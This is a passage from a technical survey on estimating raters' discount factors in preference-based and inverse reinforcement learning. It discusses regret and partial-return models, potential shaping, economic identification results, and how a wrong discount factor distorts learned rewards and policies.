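Under partial return, γ has no effect on comparisons of one-step segments, so collecting more of them doesn't help estimate it. Knox and colleagues point out that the choice of inference discount factor is then arbitrary, although different values can lead to different best policies. The designer therefore has to get γ from another source.

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters choose by regret, unlimited comparisons determine the set of best policies even when the designer doesn't know γ. The theorem assumes that every possible pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often in the data. It also assumes that the rater picks the segment with less regret more than half the time, and picks each equally often when the regrets are equal. Finally, it assumes that the fitting procedure searches every combination of reward function and discount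 factor.

The proof uses the fact that regret can't be negative. A combination that fits the data perfectly must rank all segments as the rater does. The segments at the top of this ranking have zero regret, so they contain only best actions. The fitted combination therefore gives the same best actions in each state as the rater's own, and so the same best policies.

A model can fit the rater's comparisons with a different γ from the rater's. Suppose an agent can eat a snack worth 3, which ends the task, or walk one step and then collect a prize worth 4. For a rater with γ = 0.9 who gives the walk no reward, walking is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so eating the snack has a regret of 0.6. Another rater has γ = 0.5 but enjoys the walk, which gives a reward of 1.6. Walking is then worth 1.6 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.6, and the snack has the same regret. The two raters therefore answer every comparison of one-step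 clips in the same way.

This construction works in any task with a finite number of states. Take the rater's true values Q\* and V\*, pick any other discount factor γ′ below 1, and set the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

Q\*(s, a) − γ′V\*(s′).

The new reward, discounted by γ′, gives the same values as the original reward discounted by γ, so each action's regret is also unchanged. Under the regret model, one-step comparisons therefore identify the best policy for the current task but provide no information about γ.

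The missing information matters if the task changes. If the walk to the prize takes three steps instead, the first rater values the walk at 0.9³ × 4, or about 2.9, and prefers the snack. The second rater values it at 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.3 and prefers to walk. A designer who had fitted the second rater's combination to the first rater's answers would train the wrong policy.

Longer segments do contain information about γ under the regret model. A mistake in the first step of a two-step segment lowers the score by its full regret, d, while the same mistake in the second step lowers it by γd. The designer can ask the rater to compare each flawed segment with one that contains no mistakes, then calculate the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that favour the segment without mistakes. Under the logistic model, the log-odds equal the difference in score, so dividing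 the log-odds for the second-step mistake by the log-odds for the first-step mistake gives γ.

Theoretical work on learning from comparisons often leaves this question out. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, define their learning problem with a fixed horizon and no discount factor. They describe a constant added to the reward as the only ambiguity in the ordinary single-objective case. An unknown γ can create another ambiguity.

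### A test with two-step clips

Two-step clips can also reveal γ under partial return. The test below, including its numbers, is an original calculation rather than a published result. It requires two states, a and b, whose rewards r(a) and r(b) don't depend on when the agent visits them or how it got there. The rater makes two kinds of comparison:

- Clip ab visits a and then b, and clip ba visits them in the opposite order. Their scores differ by [r(a) + γr(b)] − [r(b) + γr(a)] = (1 − γ)(r(a) − r(b)).
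- Clip aa stays in a for both steps, and clip bb stays in b. Their scores differ by (1 + γ)(r(a) − r(b)).

The logistic model makes these differences equal to the log-odds of the rater's choices. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown rewards and leaves

ρ = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so γ = (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

With a reward gap of 1 and γ = 0.9, the rater picks ab over ba 52.5 percent of the time (log-odds of 0.1) and aa over bb 87 percent of the time (log-odds of 1.9). The ratio of the log-odds is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, which gives γ = 0.9.

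A rate of 52.5 percent is hard to distinguish from 50 percent, the rate for a rater who doesn't discount at all. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, the designer needs about 3,100 comparisons of ab with ba. The whole delivery study produced 1,812 usable preferences. Even with 3,100 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for γ would run from about 0.83 to 0.97. If γ were 0.99, the rate would be 50.25 percent, and detecting the difference from 50 percent would take about 314,000 comparisons.

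The test needs far fewer comparisons if the clips are longer. If the agent spends h steps in one state and then h steps in the other, the same formula gives γʰ instead of γ. For a rater with the seven-second half-life discussed earlier, seven seconds in each state makes γʰ 0.5 and ρ 1/3. If this rater picks the clip that stays in a over the clip that stays in b 87 percent of the time, they will pick the clip that starts in a over its reverse 65 percent of the time. About 80 comparisons are enough to distinguish this from 50 percent. However, the clips last 14 seconds, so memory is more likely to affect the answers.

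The test also needs raters who make mistakes. A rater who always picks the higher score would choose ab over ba at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, so this pair would show only that γ is below 1. Knox and colleagues prove that the problem extends to rewards. In one example, a safe action gives 0, while a risky action is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. An error-free rater who judges by partial return ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the risky action is best only if the win is worth more than 10.

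### What can distort the estimate

The formula is correct only if raters score clips by discounted partial return and make logistic errors. The table shows the estimates it would give for several other raters, again with a reward gap of 1.

| How the rater chooses | ab over ba | aa over bb | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at γ = 0.9 | 52.5% | 87% | 0.90 |
| Same, but expects 0.1 more reward after a clip that ends in a | 50% | 88% | 1.00 |
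| Recency: weight 0.9 on the first step, 1 on the second | 47.5% | 87% | 1.11 |
| Discounts at 0.9, but answers at random 10% of the time | 52.2% | 83% | 0.89 |
| Discounts at 0.9, but makes noisier judgements of ab and ba | 51.2% | 87% | 0.95 |

The second rater cares where the clip ends. If ending in a brings v more future reward than ending in b, the estimate becomes γ + v/(r(a) − r(b)). A small difference in future reward can therefore completely hide the rater's impatience. To prevent this, the designer can begin and end every clip in a third state, c, and compare c-a-b-c with c-b-a-c and c-a-a-c with c-b-b-c. The future rewards then cancel. If every action has a deterministic outcome, the test is also valid for raters who judge by regret, because the starting values cancel too. But this works only in tasks where the agent can make all of these moves and any penalties for making them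 are the same across the clips.

Adding a common state doesn't correct for recency, because the test measures how much weight the second event gets relative to the first, whatever the cause. A rater who discounts at 0.9 but partly forgets the first event, giving it 0.9 of its normal weight, would appear perfectly patient. Shorter clips reduce forgetting but require many more comparisons.

In the table, random answers cause only a small error, but the error grows with the reward gap. At a gap of 3, the same 10 percent of random answers lowers the estimate to 0.83, because they keep the rate for aa over bb from approaching 100 percent. Knox and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues didn't explain why they chose 10 percent. In one of their own analyses, Knox and colleagues estimated the share of random answers from the data, which would also be the sensible approach here.

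The last rater in the table may find clips ab and ba harder to compare than aa and bb, because ab and ba contain the same events. If this halves the log-odds of choosing ab over ba, the estimated discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95. More answers to the same two questions can't show whether the rater is less impatient or finds ab and ba harder to compare, because both move the rate of choosing ab over ba towards 50 percent.

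Ordinary datasets contain information about γ for the same reason as the test, because similar events occur early in some clips and late in others. But if the reward model is a neural network that receives each step's position in the clip as an input, it can learn a smaller reward for the same event when it occurs later. Any positive γ then fits the answers equally well. Estimating γ therefore requires a reward that does not depend on a step's position.

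### Discount factors in economic data

Economists have studied the same problem for decades using people's behaviour. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly picks one of several options, and each choice affects the situations they face later. For instance, a driver decides each week whether to buy fuel, and each purchase earns points towards a reward. The economist observes how often people choose each option in each situation, and how the situations change. With logistic noise, the log-odds of one option over another equal the difference in immediate utility plus γ times the difference in expected future value.

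In 1994, John Rust showed that data of this kind don't determine the model. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what else must be specified. They assumed that people know how their choices affect future situations, and that the random part of their preferences is independent across periods. An economist can then pick any discount factor, any distribution for the random part, and any utilities for one reference option, and exactly one set of utilities for the other options will fit the observed choices.

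The reason is the same as in the snack example. The economist uses the assumed γ to calculate the future part of each option's value, subtracts it from the log-odds, and treats the remainder as immediate utility. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski, who showed in 1993 that a model with γ = 0 always fits as well as one in which people look ahead. If drivers buy fuel more often as they approach the reward, they may be looking ahead to it, or they may enjoy buying fuel more when they have many points.

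The second explanation is implausible, so economists can estimate γ by assuming that the immediate benefit of buying fuel at a given price doesn't depend on the number of points. This is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that something affects a person's future but not their current utility. Another example is an American drug plan under which patients paid 25 percent of additional costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then 100 percent until it reached $5,726. Patients who look ahead should cut back before they reach $2,510, while patients with γ = 0 should wait until they cross it.

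Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that one such restriction usually isn't enough to determine γ. It narrows γ to a set of separate values, which is finite if the economist can rule out values very close to 1. In a constructed example with three situations and two options, γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit the choices perfectly. More than one value can fit because γ affects both how much a person cares about their future and how much that future changes. The same weak response can come from caring little about a future that changes a lot or caring a great deal about one that barely changes.

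Some problems have a structure that allows only one value of γ. Rust's best-known study looked at how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. Replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero, so the future value after a replacement doesn't depend on the old engine's mileage. This makes the condition for γ a linear equation with one solution. But the economist still has to assume that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable for buses.

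A known final period can also help, because choices made with no future to consider reveal immediate utility. If utility doesn't change over time, choices in the second-to-last period then contain information about γ. Economists can also restrict utility to a formula with a few unknown numbers, which Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed can be enough to determine γ. More complicated discounting needs more restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that separating present bias from ordinary discounting requires at least two restrictions.

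All of these results require a known distribution of random preferences. Abbring and Daljord report that if this distribution can take almost any form, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data. This is a more extreme version of the problem that arises when raters find some pairs harder to compare than others.

These economists have to find a situation in which the future changes and current utility doesn't, but the designer of a preference study can create one. In the two-step test, the exclusion restriction is that visiting a state gives the same reward in either position. This assumption is fairly safe for a coin on a road, but less so for a meal, which is worth less to someone who has just eaten.

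### Fitting discounting to demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations rather than comparisons. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many algorithms for doing this assume that the designer knows the demonstrator's discount factor. A few researchers have tried to estimate it instead.

*Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Giwa and Lee, 2021) fits γ and the reward together, repeatedly adjusting both to make the observed demonstrations more probable. Its model makes the probability of a demonstration proportional to exp(U), where U is the demonstration's discounted return. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from a choice between two segments to a choice among many complete trajectories.

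Giwa and Lee tested this on simulated agents. In a grid of 25 cells where moves succeeded 70 percent of the time, the estimate was usually within 0.02 of the true γ when few cells had a reward and within 0.03 when many did. For one agent with γ = 0.8, increasing the number of demonstrations from 150 to 240 improved the estimate from 0.79 to 0.80. In a second task, which had 121 states, the algorithm accurately estimated a γ of 0.45.

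This accuracy doesn't contradict the results from economics, because Giwa and Lee restrict the reward to a time-invariant weighted sum of known features. Their formula also multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, counting from the start of the demonstration, so the same state has less influence when it comes later. This probably helps to reveal γ, as the order of events does in the two-step test. The simulated agents had a single constant γ, so the experiments don't show that the method works for people.

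The estimates can be much worse in other settings. Yao, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied several experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors. They note that not knowing these factors enlarges the set of reward functions that fit the experts' behavior. In a small test problem, they estimated discount factors of 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 for experts whose true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. These estimates rank the experts correctly but are all too high. If the same holds for raters, a designer might learn which raters are more patient but not how patient each one is.

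A designer could also start with a probability distribution over plausible values of γ and update it with the data, as *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) suggests. This makes the uncertainty about γ explicit, but if the answers are compatible with every γ, the result still depends on the starting assumptions, however many answers the designer collects.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) reverses the usual problem by assuming that the reward function is known and estimating the discount function, which doesn't have to be exponential. The data are the moments when a person switches from one action to another. If the person acts optimally, the two actions must have equal value at that moment, so the algorithm looks for the discount function that makes their values as close as possible across all observed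 switches.

This approach avoids the confusion between reward and discounting, but it doesn't work directly on a task whose reward is unknown. A designer could apply it in a practice game with known rewards, such as the delivery game, and assume that the same people discount the same way when they rate clips. That is a large assumption, because waiting for one's own points differs from watching an agent collect them.

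*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses unknown preferences and hyperbolic discounting together. It uses Bayesian inference to calculate how well each of many combinations of preferences and biases, including naive and sophisticated planning, explains an agent's choices. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work also showed that it isn't enough to treat deviations from the best policy as random noise, because someone who repeatedly makes the same mistake will seem to want its result.

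In the earlier gym example, this kind of inference gives two possible explanations for why someone buys a membership and then goes home. They may be a naive hyperbolic planner, or they may like paying for memberships. If they dislike paying, only the first explanation fits.

That last step relies on an assumption about the reward, namely that paying is unpleasant. Skalse and Abate note that earlier researchers who studied hyperbolic discounters, including Evans and colleagues and Schultheis and colleagues, didn't analyse which reward functions the data could distinguish. Skalse and Abate's own theorems show that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't determine the correct policy.

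### Separating impatience from mistakes

The broadest version of this problem doesn't depend on the form of discounting. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. They ask whether an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could work out what the person wants.

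Without further assumptions, the observer can't. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three combinations that fit perfectly but are absurd as descriptions of a person:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do in fact do, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
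- The person gets a reward of −1 for everything they do, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second combination resembles Manski's model with γ = 0, in which nobody looks ahead and immediate utility explains everything.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, can't distinguish a person who pursues their goals from one who wants the opposite and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a combination of reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any combination that fits the person's behaviour, including the true one, already contains enough information to generate that behaviour. A few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd combinations, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Reversing the signs of both the reward and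 the planner also adds very little to the program's length.

They also argue that a reasonable description of a person is considerably longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. This is a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. But the conclusion about absurd combinations doesn't require the conjecture, because simplicity gives no reason to reject these combinations even if they are only about as simple as the true description.

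The argument also applies to comparisons, because a rater's answers are behaviour. With an unrestricted preference model, any reward function can explain any set of answers. The logistic model avoids this by assuming that raters tend to choose the clip with the higher score.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few assumptions about rewards and planners, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Observation alone can't justify these judgements, so people must share assumptions that go beyond it, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares them to labelled examples in machine learning. One such assumption is that a red-faced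 person shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. The full list would be too complex to write down by hand.

Another response is to learn the planner with weaker assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues try this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version of this approach promising. That version starts from a planner that is rational apart from random noise, then adapts it to a person's systematic mistakes. This keeps the search away from absurd planners, but it assumes that people are nearly rational.

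Biases can even help a designer who knows what they are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two possible rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their action doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An overly optimistic person reveals their preference by risking the hole to head for the larger reward. Naive hyperbolic discounting can be similarly informative. Someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it reveals that exercise seemed worthwhile from a distance, while someone who foresees the temptation and stays at home reveals much less. But the designer can draw this conclusion only after deciding that the person has this bias.

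These replies deal well with the absurd combinations, because almost everyone accepts the assumptions that exclude them. They help less with discounting, where the competing explanations are all reasonable. Suppose a carefully controlled test shows that raters give an event 90 percent as much weight when it comes seven seconds later. Their answers would be the same whether they want good things sooner, think the agent could fail before then, or paid less attention towards the end of the clip. A designer should probably build a preference for sooner rewards into the policy's goal, but replace the raters' guess about failure with the true risk and correct for inattention.

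The designer could ask raters which explanation is right, for example by showing them ab and ba again and asking whether they stand by their choice. Their answers would be a new kind of evidence, but people's judgements of their own rationality aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. So a rater who first hears that impatience is a common bias may disown a preference they would otherwise have defended.

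## What a wrong discount factor does to the learned reward and policy

A designer who can't find out how a rater discounts still has to choose a discount factor for the preference model. If that choice is wrong, the consequences range from none to an agent that never finishes its task.

### Errors of inference and errors of planning

Suppose a rater with γ = 0.9 values a coin at 1 and a treasure at 1.5. In one clip the agent picks up the coin immediately, and in the other it reaches the treasure five steps later. The delay multiplies the treasure's value by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, reducing it to about 0.886. The rater slightly favours the coin, choosing it 53 percent of the time under the logistic model.

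Suppose the designer assumes γ = 1, and other comparisons have already fixed the coin's reward at 1. The only reward for the treasure that fits the rater's choices is then 0.886. An agent trained on this reward takes the coin even when both are equally near and it can have only one. It collects a reward of 1, when the rater would have wanted it to take the treasure, which is worth 1.5.

Testing the agent on the situation in the clips wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the agent takes the coin when the treasure is five steps further away, as the rater would. The mistake matters only when the delay changes, and its size depends on the delays in the clips. If the clips had shown the treasure one step further away instead of five, the designer would have given the treasure a reward of 1.35, and the agent would choose correctly when both are equally near.

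Varying the delays across clips makes the mistake easier to notice. Suppose the treasure comes at the same time as the coin in half the comparisons and five steps later in the other half. The rater picks the treasure 62 percent of the time when there is no delay and 47 percent when there is. With γ = 1, the best compromise is a treasure reward of about 1.19, which predicts 55 percent in both cases. The agent now chooses correctly when the treasure and coin are equally far away, and a designer who checks the two cases separately can see that the model doesn't fit.

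A value that is too low has the opposite effect. If the rater doesn't discount but the designer assumes γ = 0.9, a treasure that comes five steps later gets a reward of 2.54, because the designer thinks the rater has already discounted it. If the agent later chooses between the treasure and two coins, all equally near, it takes the treasure, even though the rater would prefer the coins.

In all these cases, the error is in inferring the rewards. A designer can also infer the right rewards by using the rater's discount factor, but then plan with a different one. The table shows when the agent would take the treasure under several combinations of discount factors for inference and planning. The rater's discount factor is always 0.9, and the treasure comes five steps later in the clips.

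| Inference factor | Planning factor | Learned reward for the treasure | When the agent takes the treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | If it is at most 3 steps further away than the coin |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | At any distance |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Only if it is no further away than the coin |
| 1 | 1 | 0.886 | Never |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.886 | Only if it is at least 2 steps nearer than the coin |

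With the correct rewards, an agent that plans at γ = 1 will walk any distance to the treasure, and one that plans at γ = 0.5 won't take even one extra step for it. The designer can fix either policy by retraining it with a different planning factor. Wrong rewards are more work to fix, because the designer has to fit them to the comparisons again. Changing only the planning factor from 1 to 0.9 doesn't help, because the learned reward already includes the rater's discount for five steps and planning then discounts the treasure a second time.

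### Rewards that cancel at only one discount factor

In the coin example, a smaller mistake about γ would have caused a smaller mistake about the treasure, but with other kinds of data, even a tiny mistake about γ can have a large effect.

The cause is potential shaping, a change to the reward function that preserves the best policies only at one particular γ. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state s.

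Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a three-state example to explain the problem. An agent can go straight from the start to the end or detour through a middle state. Suppose that the potential Φ is 100 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere, and that γ is 0.99. Shaping adds 99 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 99, so shaping doesn't change the value of the detour.

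If the agent plans with γ = 0.95 instead, the loss counts for only 95. The detour has gained 4, and the agent will take it even if it is really almost 4 worse than the direct route. The general formula for shaping at γ₁ splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γ₂Φ(next) − Φ(current)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(next)

For an agent that plans with γ₂, the part in square brackets is harmless shaping. The rest acts as a real reward, which the agent collects each time it enters a state where Φ isn't zero. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 and a Φ of 100, this reward is 4 per visit. With discount factors only 0.001 apart, a Φ of 4,000 produces the same reward, so a more accurate γ gives no protection unless something also limits Φ.

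Skalse and Abate's theorem applies this to inverse reinforcement learning. If the assumed γ differs at all from the demonstrator's, the learned reward function can be far from the true one, even with unlimited data. The theorem covers every behaviour model (a rule that predicts what a person with a given reward function would do) whose predictions stay the same under shaping. The standard models qualify, including perfectly optimal behaviour and Boltzmann-rational behaviour, in which a person chooses better actions more often but not always. The only condition on the environment is that actions affect what happens next.

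Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by first removing the parts of each, including shaping, that don't affect how it ranks policies at a chosen γ. They then rescale what remains of each function to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that an agent trained on one function won't score badly on the other.

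The theorem rules out any guarantee below 0.5. Even a guarantee of 0.5 would be worth very little, because that is the distance between any informative reward function and one that is zero everywhere. Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions at this distance as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. By their formula, though, a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle is a distance of 0.71.

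The proof uses a reward function that consists entirely of shaping, together with its negative. At the γ for which the shaping cancels, neither gives any reason to prefer one action to another, so both predict the same behaviour. At any other γ, they rank policies in opposite orders and are a distance of 1 apart. Two cases follow:

- The designer plans with a different γ from the one used for inference. Both functions fit the demonstrations equally well, but they recommend opposite policies. This can happen even if the inference factor is exactly right.
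- The designer uses one wrong γ for both inference and planning. Two demonstrators with these reward functions behave identically, so the designer learns the same function from both. No function can be closer than 0.5 to two functions that are a distance of 1 apart.

The Boltzmann-rational model also has a temperature, which controls how often people choose worse actions. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong temperature is harmless by this measure. If people are twice as noisy as the designer assumes, their preferences look half as strong and every learned reward is half its true size, but the best policy stays the same. A wrong γ changes rewards by different amounts depending on when they arrive, so it can change how policies rank.

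Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem about errors in the designer's model of how the environment responds to actions. The theorem is relevant to raters who discount because they think the run might stop, since the designer can represent that belief with either a lower γ or a chance of stopping at each step. A small error in either can have the same consequences in the worst case.

### How likely the worst case is

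A wrong reward function doesn't always produce a wrong policy. Suppose the designer fits a Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong γ, then plans with the same γ in the same environment. The fitted model must still predict the actions the demonstrator chose most often in each state, so the agent learns to take those actions. In the previous section's snack example, the agent did this until the walk to the prize became longer.

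Knox and colleagues raised the concern that there may be no reward function that produces the rater's best policies under a different γ. The construction used for the snack example also partly answers this concern, by showing that such a function exists for any task with a finite number of states. But other reward functions may fit the data equally well, or a preference model with the wrong γ may favour a different one.

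Skalse and Abate's test is also very strict. A behaviour model fails if even one pair of reward functions leads to a large error, however implausible those functions are for a person. They suggest a more probabilistic version, which would measure how likely a large error is when the true reward function comes from a known distribution. They also prove that any behaviour model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward fails a related test for small errors in the observed behaviour, which any finite sample contains. So failing the test for a wrong γ doesn't by itself show that a wrong γ is more dangerous than ordinary sampling error.

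Another way to avoid the worst case is to restrict the reward functions the designer considers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* required the learned reward for the delivery game to be a weighted sum of a few features, which leaves little room for shaping. The small gap between the discount factors it used for inference (1) and planning (0.999) is therefore unlikely to matter.

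Skalse and Abate warn that finding a suitable restriction isn't straightforward, not least because the allowed functions must include the true one. Simplicity alone isn't enough. Take an ordinary task that ends at a goal, and add 1 to the reward for every step that doesn't end the task and 100 to the reward for the step that does. At γ = 0.99, this adds exactly 100 to the return whether the agent finishes now, finishes later or never finishes:

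- finishing on the first step adds 100
- finishing on the second adds 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100
- never finishing adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

The addition is therefore undetectable at γ = 0.99. If the designer plans with γ = 0.999, it adds 1,000 to the return for never finishing but still only 100 for finishing immediately. The agent will avoid the goal unless the original reward makes finishing worth at least 900 more than wandering forever. A designer who inspected the learned reward would see nothing strange, since the addition is just two numbers and many hand-written reward functions have the same form.

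The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the theory. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a demonstrator can cause a large error in the learned reward. But when they tested several biases in different environments and analysed real human behaviour, the error in the learned reward consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator's actual behaviour.

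Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure the error by the straight-line distance between reward functions, without first removing differences that don't affect the policy and rescaling what remains. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for reaching a goal is very close to a reward of −0.01, although an agent would seek the goal under the first and avoid it under the second. This weakens the evidence, but the error fell so consistently that it would be surprising if the resulting policies got no better. A designer can reasonably expect a better estimate of γ to help in most tasks, but can't guarantee that it will help in any particular one.

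### Which preference models shaping affects

Skalse and Abate's theorem is about demonstrations. Whether the same argument applies to comparisons depends on whether shaping would change a rater's answers. The results in this table are inferred from the formulas for the three preference models, not taken from a published theorem. They assume that both segments have T steps and that the shaping uses the same γ as the preference model.

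| Preference model | What shaping adds to a segment's score | When the answers can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Nothing | Never |
| Bootstrapped return | −Φ(first state) | When the segments start in different states |
| Partial return | γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) | When the segments start or end in different states |

Shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same amount, Φ(s). Regret is the difference between these values, so it doesn't change, and the theorem's argument applies in full. This adds to the risk discussed earlier, that a regret model extends a wrong γ to the end of the task.

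Under bootstrapped return, the fitting procedure can cancel most of the shaping by subtracting Φ from V, the rater's estimate of the future, leaving only a term that depends on where the segment starts. If a designer always compares two segments that begin in the same state, as is natural when asking which of two continuations is better, that term is the same for both, and the shaping cannot be detected from the comparisons.

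Partial return gives the most protection. In the three-state example, shaping added 99 to the reward for entering the middle state. A partial-return model with this reward would predict that raters overwhelmingly prefer a clip of that step to a clip of the direct route, and their answers would quickly contradict it. But this protection disappears if the two clips in every pair start in the same state and end in the same state. The previous section recommended such pairs for estimating γ because they cancel the rater's expectations about the future. They also cancel shaping, so the designer also needs other pairs to determine the rewards.

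A wrong γ still distorts rewards under partial return, as with the coin and the treasure, but the length of the clips limits the distortion. The distortion goes to zero as the assumed γ approaches the true one. In the delivery study, regret describes people's preferences better than partial return does, so a designer may have to choose between a more realistic preference model and one that is less sensitive to γ.

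### Rewards learned from hyperbolic raters

If raters discount hyperbolically, the designer could in principle build that into the preference model and recover the raters' true rewards. But almost all reinforcement learning algorithms discount exponentially, so the planning stage would still discount differently from the raters.

Suppose a rater weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + t), and again values the coin at 1 and the treasure at 1.5. If the coin is available now and the treasure one step later, the treasure is worth 0.75 and the rater takes the coin. If the coin is ten steps away and the treasure eleven, they are worth 0.091 and 0.125, and the rater prefers the treasure. An exponential planner prefers the treasure in both cases if γ is above 2/3 and the coin in both if γ is below 2/3, so no value of γ matches both of the rater's choices, even though the designer knows the exact rewards.

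The designer usually won't know the exact rewards either. Skalse and Abate's 2025 study, which used the gym example, extends potential shaping to other forms of discounting. For a rater with these hyperbolic weights, the designer can add 50 to the reward for entering the middle state of the three-state example and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, with a weight of 1/2, so the two changes cancel for the rater. At a planning factor of 0.9, the loss counts for 90, which makes the detour 40 worse than it should be.

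Two of their theorems describe how widespread this problem is in tasks with a fixed maximum length, for noisy versions of all three kinds of planner from the gym example. In both, a person has one discount function, and the designer wants to predict what an agent with the same rewards but a different discount function would do.

One theorem requires only that the person and the agent give different weights to reward one step ahead. Then, in nearly every task, any reward function has an alternative that predicts the same behaviour from the person but different behaviour from the agent. If the agent discounts exponentially, even its best policy differs between the two reward functions. The hyperbolic weight above is 1/2 one step ahead, so the result applies to every planning discount factor except 0.5.

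A planning factor of 0.5 matches the first step, but the problem remains because the weights two steps ahead still differ (1/3 and 1/4). The other theorem covers such cases. If two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur in the task, the same ambiguity arises in at least one environment. This result is weaker, since that environment may look nothing like the designer's. Matching the first step may therefore be a useful approximation for short tasks, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

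These theorems assume that the designer knows the person's discount function while inferring the rewards, so they describe an error in planning. Skalse and Abate leave the case where the designer assumes the wrong function during inference to future work. Their results also concern observed behaviour rather than comparisons. If clips were compared by partial return, the comparisons would again reveal many of the hidden changes. For example, a clip that shows only the agent entering the middle state would score 50 higher.

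### Training agents with reward and punishment

The most direct human evidence comes from experiments in which people trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) examined how heavily an agent should discount this feedback. The experiments used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state. The original version of TAMER sets γ to 0, so the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback.

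Earlier projects had also used low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13 percent of its weight. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern before.

In the first experiment, Knox and Stone took feedback from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They turned each person's feedback into a fixed reward function and trained new agents on it with values of γ from 0 to 1. Keeping the rewards fixed isolated the effect of the planning factor.

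Performance fell as γ rose. At γ = 1, the agents trained on all 19 reward functions got the worst possible score, which meant they failed to reach the top within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, agents trained on 18 of the 19 got that score. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles. The learning algorithm hadn't failed, since for every trainer, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though the agents did worse at the task.

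Knox and Stone attribute this to human trainers' habit of giving more reward than punishment. Of the 46 people in two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 did so, including some whose agents were doing very badly, and the other gave equal amounts. Knox and Stone call a repeatable loop of actions that earns more reward than punishment a positive circuit. An agent in such a loop can collect reward forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the attempt and stops the reward. An average reward of 0.5 per step adds up to 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the total grows without limit, so no reward for reaching the goal can outweigh it.

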